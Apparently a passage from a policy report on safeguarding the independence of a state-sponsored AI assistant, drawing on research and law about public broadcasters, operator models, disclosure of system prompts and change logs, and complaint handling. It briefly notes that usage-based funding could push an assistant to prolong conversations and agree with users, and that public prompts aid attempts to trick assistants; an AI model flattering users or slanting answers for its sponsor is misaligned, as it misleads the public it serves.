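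Requiring people to sign in could deter them from asking some questions. An audit would almost entirely miss this effect, because it can only check answers to questions that people asked. The deterrent would most affect people who can't afford another assistant. An operator could reduce it by letting people ask general questions without signing in, and checking their identity only when they apply for something.

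## Which safeguards have kept broadcasters independent?

Governments took over broadcasters in Hungary, Poland and South Korea despite legal guarantees of fairness, while other broadcasters with similar guarantees have resisted political control for decades. Comparing many countries can help explain the difference, which matters for protecting an AI assistant from its sponsor.

### What predicts independence?

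The political scientist Chris Hanretty's *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters* (2009) compares 36 cases from democracies, mostly in Europe but also in countries such as Australia, Japan and Chile. A few broadcasters appear twice because their legal position changed considerably.

Nobody can record every conversation between ministers and editors, so Hanretty measured broadcasters' independence with a method borrowed from research on central banks. The score is 1 minus the average of two numbers. The first is the turnover rate, which is 1 divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays. The second is the share of changes of government after which the chief executive changed within six months. If chief executives last five years on average (0.2) and four in ten changes of government are soon followed by a new chief executive (0.4), the score is 0.7.

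Switzerland's SRG scored highest for independence, at 0.96. Germany's ZDF scored 0.91, the BBC 0.89 and Poland's TVP 0.75, while Hungary's MTV scored 0.36 and Bulgarian television 0.27. These figures predate the takeovers by Fidesz in Hungary and Law and Justice in Poland.

Hanretty then tested four possible explanations. The first was legal protection, measured with an index of 13 items, including who appoints the managers, how long they serve, whether politicians can dismiss them and who sets the budget. The second was the size of the news market, measured by newspaper circulation per person in 1975. The other two, how far apart the political parties were and how partisan the civil service was, made no clear difference.

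Legal protection and the news market have helped keep broadcasters independent. If two countries have equal newspaper circulation, the one with the strongest law in the sample would be expected to score about 0.28 points higher on independence than the one with the weakest, roughly the difference between the BBC and South Africa's SABC. Doubling newspaper circulation corresponds to an increase of about 0.09 points. Together with a correction for the inflated newspaper sales of communist countries, these two factors account for just over half of the variation in independence.

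Hanretty argues that a large news market produces journalists with shared professional standards. If any competent reporter would cover a story in much the same way, a politician gains less by replacing the reporter. The law then makes intervention harder for politicians who still want to attempt it.

#### Weak points in the comparison

The result for legal protection is partly circular. Long terms and strict limits on dismissal count towards the legal protection index, and the independence score depends on how long chief executives stay. A law that sets long terms would therefore tend to raise the independence score even if ministers pressured the newsroom every day. The result is also fairly fragile, because legal protection was not statistically significant at the conventional level (p = 0.087) when Hanretty included all four explanations.

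The score can mislead about individual broadcasters too. The score of Italy's RAI fell from 0.81 to 0.42 after a reform in 1993, yet Hanretty concludes in his own history of RAI that the reform reduced political parties' influence over hiring. Chief executives had lasted longer before 1993 partly because the parties had other ways to get what they wanted.

#### Who should appoint the board?

In the six countries Hanretty studied closely (Britain, Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Spain and Sweden), governments appointed the least partisan boards, while parliaments tended to appoint more partisan ones. He had expected boards to be less partisan when more parties had to agree on the members, but parties that have to share out seats may find it easier to fill their own than to agree on neutral people.

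This finding is better evidence against dividing board seats between parties than for letting a minister appoint the board. Britain and Sweden probably had customs that restrained ministers, and another country can't acquire those customs by copying the laws. Hanretty himself thought appointment by the government would be unwise in Italy.

#### Rules as a defence

Written editorial rules gave several broadcasters a practical defence. Irish politicians once complained that the broadcaster RTÉ had broken an agreement with the parties by inviting the head of a farmers' association onto a programme. RTÉ pointed out that the agreement covered only politicians. A broadcaster without such rules has to defend its judgement, which is easier to attack.

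Editorial rules don't always protect managers. The BBC tried to defend its reporting on the case for the Iraq war by citing its editorial guidelines, but its chair and director general both resigned after a judicial inquiry in 2004. Hanretty also found few cases of broadcasters copying their rules from journalists' associations or news agencies, so this part of the explanation is less secure than the correlation suggests.

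### Does independence make the public better informed?

*Auntie Knows Best* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2012) uses 2010 surveys from Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway and South Korea to compare what viewers of public and commercial television news knew. People answered 10 to 16 questions about current affairs, sport and entertainment.

People who already follow politics may prefer public television, which would make it look more informative than it is. The researchers therefore matched people who watched public television news at least five days a week with people who watched it less but were similar in age, education, interest in news, and use of newspapers and radio. They then did the same for commercial news.

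In Norway, Canada and Japan, people who watched public or commercial television news tended to know more, but the link was stronger for public television. In Britain, regular BBC viewers knew more than similar people who watched less of it, while regular viewers of the commercial channel ITV knew less. BBC viewers even did better on sport and entertainment. In South Korea, watching either public or commercial news made almost no difference, and in Italy regular viewers of public television knew slightly less.

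Soroka and colleagues then compared these results with Hanretty's index of legal protection. The public broadcasters with the strongest protection, in Britain and Norway, had the largest advantage over commercial news. RAI had the weakest protection and no advantage. The advantage also tended to be larger where public money made up more of a broadcaster's income. O'Mahen (2015) proposes that this is because subsidised broadcasters depend less on advertising and so can spend more time on public affairs.

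Six countries are too few to separate these influences. Norway and Britain had strong legal protection, generous public funding and large audiences, so any of these could explain the result, as could differences in schooling or newspapers. The matching also leaves out anything the survey didn't measure, such as how much people enjoy facts. Viewers can learn ministers' names from a biased bulletin, so a well-informed audience doesn't prove that coverage was fair.

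Both studies also leave open whether good laws protect broadcasters or whether politicians who already respect broadcasters pass good laws. An ordinary law protects a broadcaster only while the government lacks the votes or the will to change it. Hanretty rated Spain's 2006 law on the broadcaster RTVE at 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the previous law, and expected it to make RTVE much more independent. In 2012 a new government with an absolute majority in parliament changed the law by decree so that such a majority could choose RTVE's president without the opposition.

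### Germany's distance from the state

Germany puts the main protection in its constitution, which a parliamentary majority can't easily change. A single clause of the Basic Law of 1949 guarantees freedom of reporting by broadcast, and the Federal Constitutional Court has developed detailed rules from it.

#### The 1961 ruling

In 1960 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, set up a company to run a second national television channel, and the federal government came to own all of it. Several states sued, and on 28 February 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against Adenauer. It held that the constitution left broadcasting to the states, apart from the technical side of transmission. It also held that neither a government nor a company it controlled could run a broadcaster, because the constitution protected the freedom of broadcasting.

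The court also said a lawful broadcaster would need governing bodies in which all significant groups in society have influence, and binding principles that secure a minimum of balance, objectivity and mutual respect. The states then founded ZDF themselves. The principle behind the ruling, which lawyers call *Staatsferne* (distance from the state), allows the state to create and finance a broadcaster but not to dominate it.

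#### One third of the seats

In 2009 politicians nonetheless interfered in a senior appointment at ZDF. The director general wanted to renew the contract of the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, but needed the approval of a 14-member administrative council, six of whose members represented governments. Members close to the Christian Democrats, led by Roland Koch, the premier of Hesse, blocked the renewal. Hanretty's score would not have reflected the affair because ZDF kept the same director general throughout.

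Two states challenged ZDF's rules in the Constitutional Court. In March 2014 the court held that people with ties to the state, including ministers, members of parliament, senior political officials and party representatives, could fill at most one third of the seats on each supervisory body. It reasoned that each of them should be matched by at least two members without such ties. The court also required that governments have no decisive say in choosing those other members. Members had to be free from instructions and removable only for an important reason.

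State-affiliated members had held 44 per cent of the seats on ZDF's larger council, the television council. The states cut that council from 77 members to 60, of whom 20 have ties to the state. One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought the ruling too lenient and wanted to exclude members of governments almost entirely.

The one-third limit prevents a government from filling ZDF's council directly, but it doesn't ensure that the other members are neutral. A delegate from a church, a trade union or a business association can be a loyal party supporter, and council members have long met in informal groups that lean left or right.

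#### The fee commission

The court applied the same principle to money in 1994, when it ruled that politicians must not use the fee to influence programmes. The ruling led to a three-step procedure. The broadcasters first state how much they need. A commission of 16 independent experts, known as the KEF, then checks whether the plans fall within the broadcasters' remit and use money economically, without judging the programmes. Finally, the states set the fee in a treaty that all 16 state parliaments must approve.

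The states may depart from the commission's figure only for narrow reasons, such as an excessive burden on households, and must explain those reasons. In 2020 the commission recommended raising the monthly fee from €17.50 to €18.36. Fifteen states agreed, but in Saxony-Anhalt the Christian Democrats and the far-right AfD opposed the increase. The state's premier, Reiner Haseloff, withdrew the bill before the two parties could vote it down together.

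Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in July 2021 that Saxony-Anhalt had violated broadcasting freedom by blocking an increase in the broadcasting fee. Under the existing system, a single state could not block an increase, and Saxony-Anhalt had given no adequate reason for doing so. The court put the new fee into effect itself, about seven months after it was due, going further than most courts have to protect a broadcaster's income.

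#### The dispute over the present fee

The states have since delayed an increase in the fee, which remains €18.36. The commission recommended €18.94 from 2025, but the states did not approve it, and the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF went to the Constitutional Court in late 2024. The court has postponed its decision for a second time, to the first quarter of 2027, according to SatelliFax's *Bericht* (2026).

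The fee raised about €8.72 billion in 2025, according to *Erträge aus Rundfunkbeitrag sinken um 20 Millionen Euro* (2026). By simple proportion, the 58-cent increase would be worth roughly €275 million a year. By the end of 2026, the broadcasters will have gone without it for two years.

The states do have an argument, because early in 2026 the commission itself lowered its recommendation to €18.64, starting in 2027, which suggests that the broadcasters could manage with less than it had first thought. But the states have not carried out the lower recommendation either. SatelliFax reports that some states have so far blocked a proposed reform under which an increase would go ahead unless enough states objected.

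Critics of the German system object that households must pay a fee that neither they nor their elected representatives can effectively refuse. The objection is serious because a protected income also removes some of the pressure to respond to viewers. But in October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court held that the duty to pay could become unconstitutional if public broadcasting as a whole grossly failed to offer diverse and balanced programmes over a long period. That standard is very hard to meet, though it does link the fee to the service that justifies it.

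### Europe's minimum standards

Countries without a court like Germany's can still be taken to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases from the 46 members of the Council of Europe. The court set a minimum standard in *Manole and Others v. Moldova* on 17 September 2009.

Nine journalists at Teleradio-Moldova, the public broadcaster, complained of political control after the Communist Party won power in 2001. They said managers banned certain words and subjects and kept opposition voices off the air. The court found that from 2001 to 2006 the television news had strongly favoured the president and government and given the opposition little access. One party controlled the presidency, the government and parliament, and the law did nothing to ensure political balance among the broadcaster's managers and supervisors.

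The court held that a state which sets up a public broadcaster must guarantee, in law and in practice, that it offers a pluralistic service, and that Moldova had violated freedom of expression by failing to do so. That duty mattered especially because Teleradio-Moldova had almost no national competition. The ruling obliged Moldova to change its law, but it came seven years after the journalists had applied to the court, when the Communists had already lost their majority.

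#### Article 5 of the Media Freedom Act

The European Union has since gone further with its European Media Freedom Act, which came into force in May 2024 and has applied in full since 8 August 2025 (Lacourt, 2025, *The European Media Freedom Act becomes applicable*). According to the foreword to *The EMFA and safeguards to media pluralism* (Albanesi, Bailly and colleagues, 2026), the Act proves that lawmakers thought the earlier rules, including the case law from Strasbourg, were not enough. Article 5 covers public service media in four paragraphs.

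Paragraph 1 requires member states to ensure that public media are editorially and functionally independent and impartially offer a plurality of information and opinions. Each country still defines its broadcaster's remit.

Paragraph 2 requires that the head of management and the management board be appointed through open procedures, using criteria set in advance, for terms long enough for them to be independent in practice. A country may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, when they no longer meet the conditions for the job. It must notify them beforehand and give reasons, and they must be able to challenge the dismissal in court. The paragraph does not specify who should appoint them, and it has no equivalent of Germany's one-third limit.

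Paragraph 3 requires funding procedures to follow transparent and objective criteria set in advance, and the funding itself to be adequate, sustainable and predictable. The article does not require a licence fee. Laugée (2026) reports in *Service public de l'audiovisuel en Europe* that only a third of the countries in the European Broadcasting Union relied on a licence fee or other levies in 2024.

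Paragraph 4 requires an independent body, or some other mechanism free from government influence, to monitor how the first three paragraphs are applied and publish the results. This could be the most useful paragraph in practice, because it should produce regular evidence before a crisis.

In June 2026, Hungary's new parliament ended the terms of public media's senior executives, which is hard to reconcile with the limits on dismissal in paragraph 2. Hungary could reply that it had to remove them to meet the duty of impartiality in paragraph 1. The article doesn't explain how a country should repair a broadcaster that a previous government captured.

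#### Enforcement so far

The European Commission can enforce the Act by suing a member state. It took the first step against Hungary on 11 December 2025 by sending a formal notice. The complaint covered public service media, interference with journalists, weak protection for their sources, and the distribution of state advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Infringement procedure against Hungary for failing to comply with EMFA and AVMSD*. Hungary had two months to reply, after which the Commission could issue a formal opinion, according to Telex's *European Commission launches infringement procedure over conditions in Hungarian media* (2025). The Commission could then take the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

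Hungarian voters removed the government four months after the notice, so the case is poor evidence of whether the Commission can make an unwilling government comply. M1's slanted coverage of the 2026 campaign shows that the notice had no quick effect. The *Media Freedom Report 2026* (2026) by Liberties, a European network of civil liberties groups, found that governments had largely ignored the Commission's earlier recommendations on media freedom, most of which the Commission had repeated for years.

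Czechia may provide a better test. Prime minister Andrej Babiš's government held a rushed overnight vote on public media funding on 24 October 2026, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Czechia* (2026). The plan would replace licence fees with money from the state budget. The EPP Group, the centre-right alliance in the European Parliament, warns in *Czech public media independence under threat* that this could undermine the broadcasters' independence. The group includes Czech parties that oppose Babiš, but its concern is reasonable. Budget funding isn't unlawful in itself, but whether it meets Article 5 depends mainly on whether Czech law would fix the amount by objective criteria for several years or let ministers reconsider it every autumn.

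### Britain's charter review

The EU's Media Freedom Act does not apply in Britain. The BBC's protection comes largely from its royal charter, which expires at the end of 2027. The monarch grants the charter on ministers' advice, and Parliament does not have to vote on it. The BBC therefore has to negotiate its future roughly every ten years with the government its journalists are reporting on. Ministers also have a large part in choosing five of the BBC's 14 board members, including the chair, although these members need not have political ties.

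The British Broadcasting Challenge, a coalition of civil society groups, wants a permanent BBC free from government influence. More than 110,000 people and organisations responded to the government's consultation on the next charter, according to the coalition's *BBC Charter Review*.

A permanent charter would remove the expiry date that gives ministers their bargaining power. It could also remove the main occasion for the public to reconsider what the BBC is for, but regular reviews could continue without putting the BBC's existence in doubt. A bigger problem is that ministers might still be able to amend a permanent charter whenever they liked. Britain's 2013 charter on press regulation offers a model, because changing it requires a two-thirds majority in both houses of Parliament.

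Two parliamentary committees reported in autumn 2026, and both gave priority to funding and audience reach. In a letter of 18 September, the Lords communications committee wrote that any new duties for the BBC must come with enough funding or with cuts elsewhere. It saw no obvious benefit in giving the BBC a broad new purpose of driving economic growth, which could distort its choice of programmes. It also noted that broadcast television reached 92 per cent of people each week in 2015 but only 54 per cent in 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026). The BBC will therefore depend more on platforms such as YouTube, and the committee wants minimum terms for its agreements with them, with legislation if voluntary ones fail.

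On 1 October, the Commons culture committee called the BBC charter review a fork in the road and warned of managed decline as fewer people pay the licence fee, according to UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026). It urged the BBC to seek new sources of revenue. This could make the BBC less dependent on ministers, but it might also make the BBC less effective at informing people. Soroka and colleagues found that the public broadcasters that relied more on commercial income had less of an advantage in doing so.

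By the start of December, the government had not published the White Paper that will set out its decisions. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that "we haven't made a decision" on the licence fee (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*). By then, speculation about a charge on streaming had fuelled a petition with 600,000 signatures. The charter was due to expire in 13 months, and the BBC still did not know where most of its income would come from after that.

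### Ranking the safeguards

The list below ranks the safeguards roughly by the strength of the evidence for them. Court rulings that changed what a government did are the strongest evidence, followed by correlations between countries, and then by promising designs that nobody has tried.

| Safeguard | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Constitutional protection that independent courts enforce | German rulings stopped Adenauer's company, changed ZDF's councils and raised the fee | Courts can be slow, and governments can capture them |
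| 2. Long terms and strict limits on dismissal | Hanretty's comparison, and the early removal of managers in captured broadcasters | They also protect partisan managers |
| 3. A limit on seats for the state and parties | Governing sides held majorities on the appointing bodies in Hungary, Poland and South Korea | Parties can find allies among the other members |
| 4. Professional newsroom rules | Hanretty's histories of six broadcasters | They take years to develop |
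| 5. An independent body that calculates funding | Germany's fee increase of 2021 | Politicians can delay the final decision |
| 6. European standards | The *Manole* ruling | Enforcement has come late |
| 7. A permanent charter | None yet from Britain | Ministers may be able to amend it |

Independent funding ranks low among the safeguards even though governments can do great damage with money, as the closure of Greece's ERT and the end of federal funding in the United States show. Those cases don't show that a funding commission can prevent cuts. Germany's commission succeeded in 2021 only because the Constitutional Court enforced its recommendation, and the states have kept the fee unchanged while the court has delayed its next ruling. Hanretty also found that governments in the countries he studied closely seldom used their power over the licence fee to influence broadcasters. That may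 be because they preferred to use appointments. If so, protecting only appointments could lead a determined government to use the budget instead.

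## Who should run a public assistant, and who should hear complaints about it?

A government that sponsors an assistant can run it through a department, set up a new corporation, assign it to an existing broadcaster or hire private companies. It can also fund an open model and let other organisations offer it to the public. The choice affects who can pressure the operator and how the operator handles complaints. An operator that answers only to the sponsoring ministry has little reason to uphold a complaint that embarrasses the ministry.

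### Five possible operators

#### A government department

The Government Digital Service announced the public launch of GOV.UK Chat, Britain's chatbot guide to government services, in the GOV.UK app on 14 May (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users that week, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on.

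A government department is well suited to running an assistant that explains official rules, because it already publishes them. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the service, describes software that searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages and picks up new or amended pages as officials publish them. A minister also has to account to Parliament for wrong answers. But the same minister benefits from flattering ones, so a department is a poor choice to run a chatbot that discusses politics.

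The department depends on a foreign company too. GOV.UK Chat has switched from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Claude, from the American company Anthropic. The team built the system to accept new models, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), so it can replace a supplier that raises its prices. Officials run Claude in accounts they control on Amazon's servers, and Anthropic doesn't see the questions. This protects users' privacy, but Britain still relies on a foreign model.

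#### A chartered corporation

Brandon Jackson proposed a "British AI Corporation", modelled roughly on the BBC, in a collection by Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues (2024) for the London think tank Chatham House. Jackson starts from polls that found only 18 per cent of the British public trusted technology companies to build AI responsibly, and 14 per cent trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. A third kind of institution might do better than either.

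The corporation's charter would give it a mission to strengthen fairness, honesty and creativity. The government would provide about £250 million to start it, along with preferential access to public computing. After that, most of its income would come from people and organisations using its products, including public bodies that now buy from private contractors. It would pay museums, archives and similar institutions for their data. It could also switch off a feature that made life less fair.

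Chatham House attributes the BBC's early success partly to income from use, because the broadcaster took a share of the price of each radio set and so had to make programmes people wanted. But this income went to the original company, owned by radio manufacturers, and the public corporation that replaced it relied mainly on the licence fee. Funding an assistant through usage also gives its operator a reason to make it prolong conversations and agree with users, which could conflict with a duty of impartiality.

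The best objection concerns quality, because the £250 million would not go far towards training models that rival the best American ones. That sum is less than twice the budget of BBC Jam, a website for schoolchildren, and Jackson expected the money to pay hundreds of experts for several years. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK doesn’t need its own ChatGPT* argues for funding a national laboratory for open-source AI instead, which would build and maintain tools that others can use. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, later unveiled a £400 million plan for British AI, and the start-up Cosine announced a model trained entirely on British infrastructure, as City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reported. A corporation could license such a model and depend less on foreign companies, though no less on private ones.

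A corporation that rented or adapted other people's models could spend its money on fine-tuning, retrieval and editors instead. This plan is less ambitious than Jackson's, but £250 million would be a reasonable budget for it.

#### An existing broadcaster

IPPR, the think tank that counted the sources in chatbots' news answers, wants public funding for a BBC-led AI news service. Its *Revealed* (2026) argues that a few companies now control the main way people reach news. ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers didn't use the BBC, but Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5 per cent of the news questions and Perplexity for 36 per cent, so people's access to its journalism depends on which product they use. IPPR also wants AI companies to pay for news through collective licences, and standard labels showing the sources of each answer. Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a 'force for good'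 in local news?* summarises what IPPR hopes AI news could add, including better access for people who don't speak English, disabled people and people in places with little local coverage.

A broadcaster already has editors, a rulebook, a complaints department and an outside regulator. A new corporation might need ten years to build all that. But most of broadcasters' experience with AI doesn't involve live conversations. In 2025, for example, the BBC tried out AI-written summaries of its articles. Journalists checked the summaries before publication, which nobody can do with an assistant's replies in a live conversation.

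Other news organisations have the strongest objection to a BBC assistant. News publishers told researchers that they expect to lose 43 per cent of their search traffic over three years, and a free BBC assistant that summarised the day's events could take more. IPPR's collective licences would help if the BBC also had to buy them and link to the publishers it used. Newsrooms also have no particular skill in explaining subjects such as housing benefit. The BBC would take on a new risk while negotiating its charter, because one false answer about a minister could harm it more than it would harm a chatbot company.

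#### A private company under contract

Companies can offer strong models quickly, and a minister can't simply give their engineers orders. But the public may never see the terms of their contracts with the government. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that governments often keep such contracts confidential, and assume that more exist than anyone has documented.

How a government buys access to a model matters a good deal for oversight. It can pay for each request to a model on the supplier's servers, which is the quickest way to start but leaves security and availability to the supplier. Or it can buy a dedicated copy, which Lu and colleagues describe as more stable because the version does not change unexpectedly. An auditor can test that copy and know that the public is still using the same model days later. A dedicated copy tends to be cheaper for heavy use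 and more expensive for light use.

A government could give the operator a fixed term of several years, so that it doesn't have to please the ministry every year to keep its contract, while requiring it to be able to change the underlying model at any time. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, advises governments against long contracts while models keep overtaking one another. It compared models' answers to more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about public services with the official guidance, and found that small models often did about as well as large ones at lower cost.

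Dependence on a foreign supplier is the hardest problem to solve with a contract. The supplier's government may restrict exports, or the company may drop an unprofitable product. Lu and colleagues recommend using several suppliers of software and hardware. A second model helps only if the operator has already tested it with the public's questions. Otherwise, the operator may discover during an emergency that it can't answer in Maltese, for example.

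#### An open model with many hosts

Supporters of "public AI" want governments to fund AI as they fund libraries or roads. In *Position*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing a model is not enough, because most people lack the computers and skills to run it. They want public money to pay for running and improving models as well as training them, and publicly accountable institutions to host them. The Swiss model Apertus is already a partial example. Its main host, the non-profit Public AI Inference Utility, offers it free on computers lent by donors in several countries.

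This arrangement offers the best protection against interference by a single government. If a ministry pressed one host to change its system prompt, people could still use the same model through a university or a library. Companies can also end free access to a product, as Alibaba did in April 2026 with Qwen Code, its programming tool, but a government can't withdraw copies of a model that others already hold.

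Critics reply that public technology projects are often slow and badly run, and that governments can capture them. Tan and colleagues accept the concern but point to the internet, GPS and the physics laboratory CERN as public successes. Those examples show that governments can pay for excellent technology, but none of them had to answer voters' questions about the government. Quality is a more immediate worry. Tan and colleagues concede that models from the largest current European public project are unremarkable compared with Alibaba's or DeepSeek's, and Vincent and colleagues warned in 2023 that public AI must compete with private options or risk becoming irrelevant. It also becomes harder to tell who is responsible for errors. If a Swiss model running on a donated computer in another country gave a false answer, the user would need to know which organisation has to correct it.

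#### Comparing the five

| Operator | Independence from ministers | Accountability | Likely quality | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Low | Clear, through Parliament | Good on official rules | Modest for a narrow guide |
| Chartered corporation | High if ministers don't choose its board | Charter and regulator | Uncertain if it trains its own model | About £250 million to start |
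| Existing broadcaster | The same as the broadcaster's | Existing rules and regulator | Strong on news, weak on benefits | Lower, since the editors are already there |
| Private company | Moderate, until the contract is up for renewal | Weak if the contract is secret | Probably the highest | Fees that may rise |
| Open model, many hosts | High | Unclear unless each host accepts responsibility | Behind the best private models | Training and hosting |

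It makes sense for a government department to run a guide to public services. For a general chatbot, a chartered body at arm's length from government is probably best, provided that it buys or adapts models and doesn't insist on training one from scratch. It should keep an open model in reserve, even if that model is somewhat worse. A country could also have its public broadcaster answer questions about news and politics, but only if the broadcaster is trusted and independent.

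### What the operator should disclose

The operator first needs a published charter that states what the assistant is for, which duties it has and who may change them. It should also publish the system prompt. The usual objection is that a public prompt helps people trick the assistant into breaking its rules. This risk is real, and DSIT acknowledges in its record that nobody can guarantee that every such attempt on GOV.UK Chat will fail. The operator could therefore keep a few security instructions private and show them only to the regulator. Instructions about politics, tone and sources should be public, because this security reason does not apply to them.

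A published prompt is useful only if it is the one the assistant uses, so the operator also needs a public log of changes. Each entry should give the date, the old and new wording, the reason, the person who approved the change and the results of tests before and after it. DSIT's record gives the exact version of Claude behind GOV.UK Chat, which is a good start. But it dates from October 2025 and describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, not the service that opened in May. Pages used for retrieval change every day, so there the operator would only need to log the rules for including documents and every document that someone removes by hand.

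Requests from government belong in a separate public record. It should include requests from ministers, their advisers, officials and the governing party, including those made by telephone. Most would be harmless, such as a department pointing out that a benefit rate has changed. The operator should publish the text of each request and its response within, say, 30 days, or within two days during an election campaign. If a request concerns a genuine security matter, the regulator should see it immediately and decide how long it stays secret. The record can't capture unspoken pressure, such as an official's visible disapproval at a budget meeting, but it would make written instructions risky and give employees a rule to cite when they refuse informal ones.

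Outside auditors can then test whether the assistant behaves as the charter promises. Tan and colleagues cite four assurance levels proposed by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. At Level 1, roughly today's practice, outsiders run limited tests with restricted access. Level 4 would be reliable enough for an international treaty. Tan and colleagues think public funding could make Levels 3 and 4 normal, because a government can require access and saved versions of the assistant as a condition of funding. A check on political fairness hardly needs Level 4 assurance, but the auditors must have the saved versions, and someone other than the operator must choose the auditors.

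When an audit or a complaint finds an error, the operator should correct the cause, test differently worded versions of the question and publish a dated correction. Changing one answer isn't enough, because the next user will phrase the question differently.

Finally, a regulator independent of the sponsor must be able to enforce all this. In Britain no regulator clearly has that job. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots only if they let users interact with each other, search the internet or produce pornography, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026). Its rules concern illegal content and harm to children, not political balance. Ofcom has the most relevant experience, but Parliament would have to give it the power. Parliament should also stop the minister who sponsors the assistant from appointing the people who oversee this work.

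### How broadcasting complaints work in Britain

Anyone can complain to Ofcom about a television or radio programme. Section 117 of the Broadcasting Act 1996 (*Part V The Broadcasting Standards Commission*) requires broadcasters to keep recordings of television programmes for 90 days and radio programmes for 42, so that Ofcom can check what was broadcast.

Complaints about the BBC normally go to the BBC first. After the first reply, a viewer can ask the BBC to look again, and after the second, the viewer can ask the BBC's own complaints unit for a final review (Ofcom, 2017, updated November 2026). The viewer can go to Ofcom only after that review, unless the BBC misses its deadlines or the case is exceptional, for example because the programme may cause physical harm. Ofcom decides whether the complaint raises an issue serious enough to investigate and publishes the outcome in a fortnightly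 bulletin. It can also investigate without a complaint, and fine the BBC for serious or repeated breaches.

Few complaints lead to a finding of breach. The regulator Ofcom closed 65,968 complaints about 8,544 cases in the year to March 2026, completed 25 investigations and found 14 breaches, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* gives 72,442 complaints, 57 investigations and 33 breaches for the year before. Investigations and breaches both fell by more than half, so the figures don't show that programmes improved.

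The number of complaints is a poor guide to how serious a problem is. Between January and August 2025, more than half of the complaints about the commercial broadcaster ITV concerned the dating show *Love Island*, and Ofcom rejected all of them, according to Walsh, Perkins and Modell's *More than half of ITV complaints were about one show*. A regulator of assistants should expect organised campaigns too, and shouldn't decide what to investigate based on their size.

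#### The BBC's online code

Ofcom has extended this system to the BBC's websites, apps and social media accounts. On 19 November, its *Statement* (2026) introduced a new code that covers written text as well as video and sound. If the BBC put an AI news assistant on its website, the code would presumably apply to the answers, though Ofcom wrote it for items that everyone can see.

Complaint deadlines are already harder to set for online text than for broadcasts, because an editor can change an article after publishing it. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) proposed giving people 30 working days to complain from when the BBC "first posted" an item. Under the proposal, a significant change to the item's content or prominence can restart that period, but correcting a spelling mistake normally wouldn't.

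An assistant's answer has no posting date, because the software writes it for one person. The time limit for complaints should run from the day that person received the answer.

### What breaks when the answer is private

Ofcom treats a thousand complaints about the same programme as one case. An assistant might have worded its answer differently for each person, so a regulator that followed Ofcom's method would have a thousand cases. If 10 million people each receive 10 answers a day, and one answer in a million leads to a complaint, the regulator would receive 100 complaints a day, or 36,500 a year. That is more than four times the number of cases Ofcom closed last year. The regulator would have to group complaints by subject and version of the assistant, and investigate the pattern.

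The evidence for a complaint is also weaker. Only the user received the answer, and asking the question again may produce a different one. A screenshot can be forged, or can leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for a one-sided reply. The operator has logs, but it is also the organisation under investigation.

Existing arrangements for GOV.UK Chat cover little of this. In the appeals and reviews section of its record, DSIT says only that the tool makes no decisions and just summarises guidance. Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, lets people complain to the department's data protection officer and then the Information Commissioner, but only about personal data. Someone who missed a payment because of a wrong summary would have to use the department's general complaints procedure.

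#### A receipt in place of a recording

The assistant could attach a digital signature to each answer. The service would calculate this code from the text with a secret key, and anyone could check it with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes even one word of the text. The signed text should also include the user's question, the time, and the version numbers of the model, system prompt and retrieval settings. The user's phone would store the signed text and its signature as a receipt.

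A receipt proves what the assistant wrote, so the operator doesn't have to keep a copy. GOV.UK Chat's users can clear their history from their own devices, but the department keeps the conversations on its servers for 12 months. That is four times as long as a broadcaster must keep a television programme, and the conversations are far more personal. With receipts, an operator could delete most conversations within weeks. People who use a telephone line, as many older Koreans may, would need a reference number by text message, and a recording if they agree to one.

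### One complaint, from screenshot to ruling

In the earlier hypothetical election over raising the pension age from 66 to 68, a care worker asks a state-sponsored chatbot 12 days before the vote whether the rise is fair. The chatbot gives the government's reasons in detail, then states that critics have no realistic alternative. The care worker takes a screenshot and presses the complaint button.

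The app finds the receipt that matches the screenshot and asks permission to send it. The care worker agrees, but first removes an earlier question about a medical condition. The regulator can see that a message is missing and can ask what it was about, but doesn't need its text. The complaint goes first to the operator, which has two days to reply because of the election. The operator replies that the answer was unfortunate but not typical, and the care worker takes the case to the regulator.

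The regulator now has to find out whether this was one bad answer or a pattern. It uses the version numbers on the receipt to load a saved copy of the assistant, then asks the question 200 times. The assistant dismisses the critics' case in 124 of the answers (62 per cent). The regulator then asks 200 times whether it is fair to keep the pension age at 66, and the assistant dismisses the government's case in only 12 answers (6 per cent), a difference too large to be explained by chance.

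The change log contains a possible cause. Nine days before the complaint, the operator added an instruction to describe proposals as unrealistic if they lacked an official costing. The finance ministry had suggested it, according to the record of government requests. Only the government can order an official costing, so the instruction favours the government, even though it names no party and might look prudent. When the regulator deletes the line from its copy and repeats the test, the assistant dismisses the critics 9 times in 200.

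People had about 18,000 conversations with the chatbot about pensions during those nine days. The regulator checks an anonymous random sample of 400 and finds the fault in 100 of them. The rate is lower than in the test because many people only asked how to claim. Based on the sample, about 4,500 of the 18,000 conversations had the fault, with a margin of error of about 800 either way.

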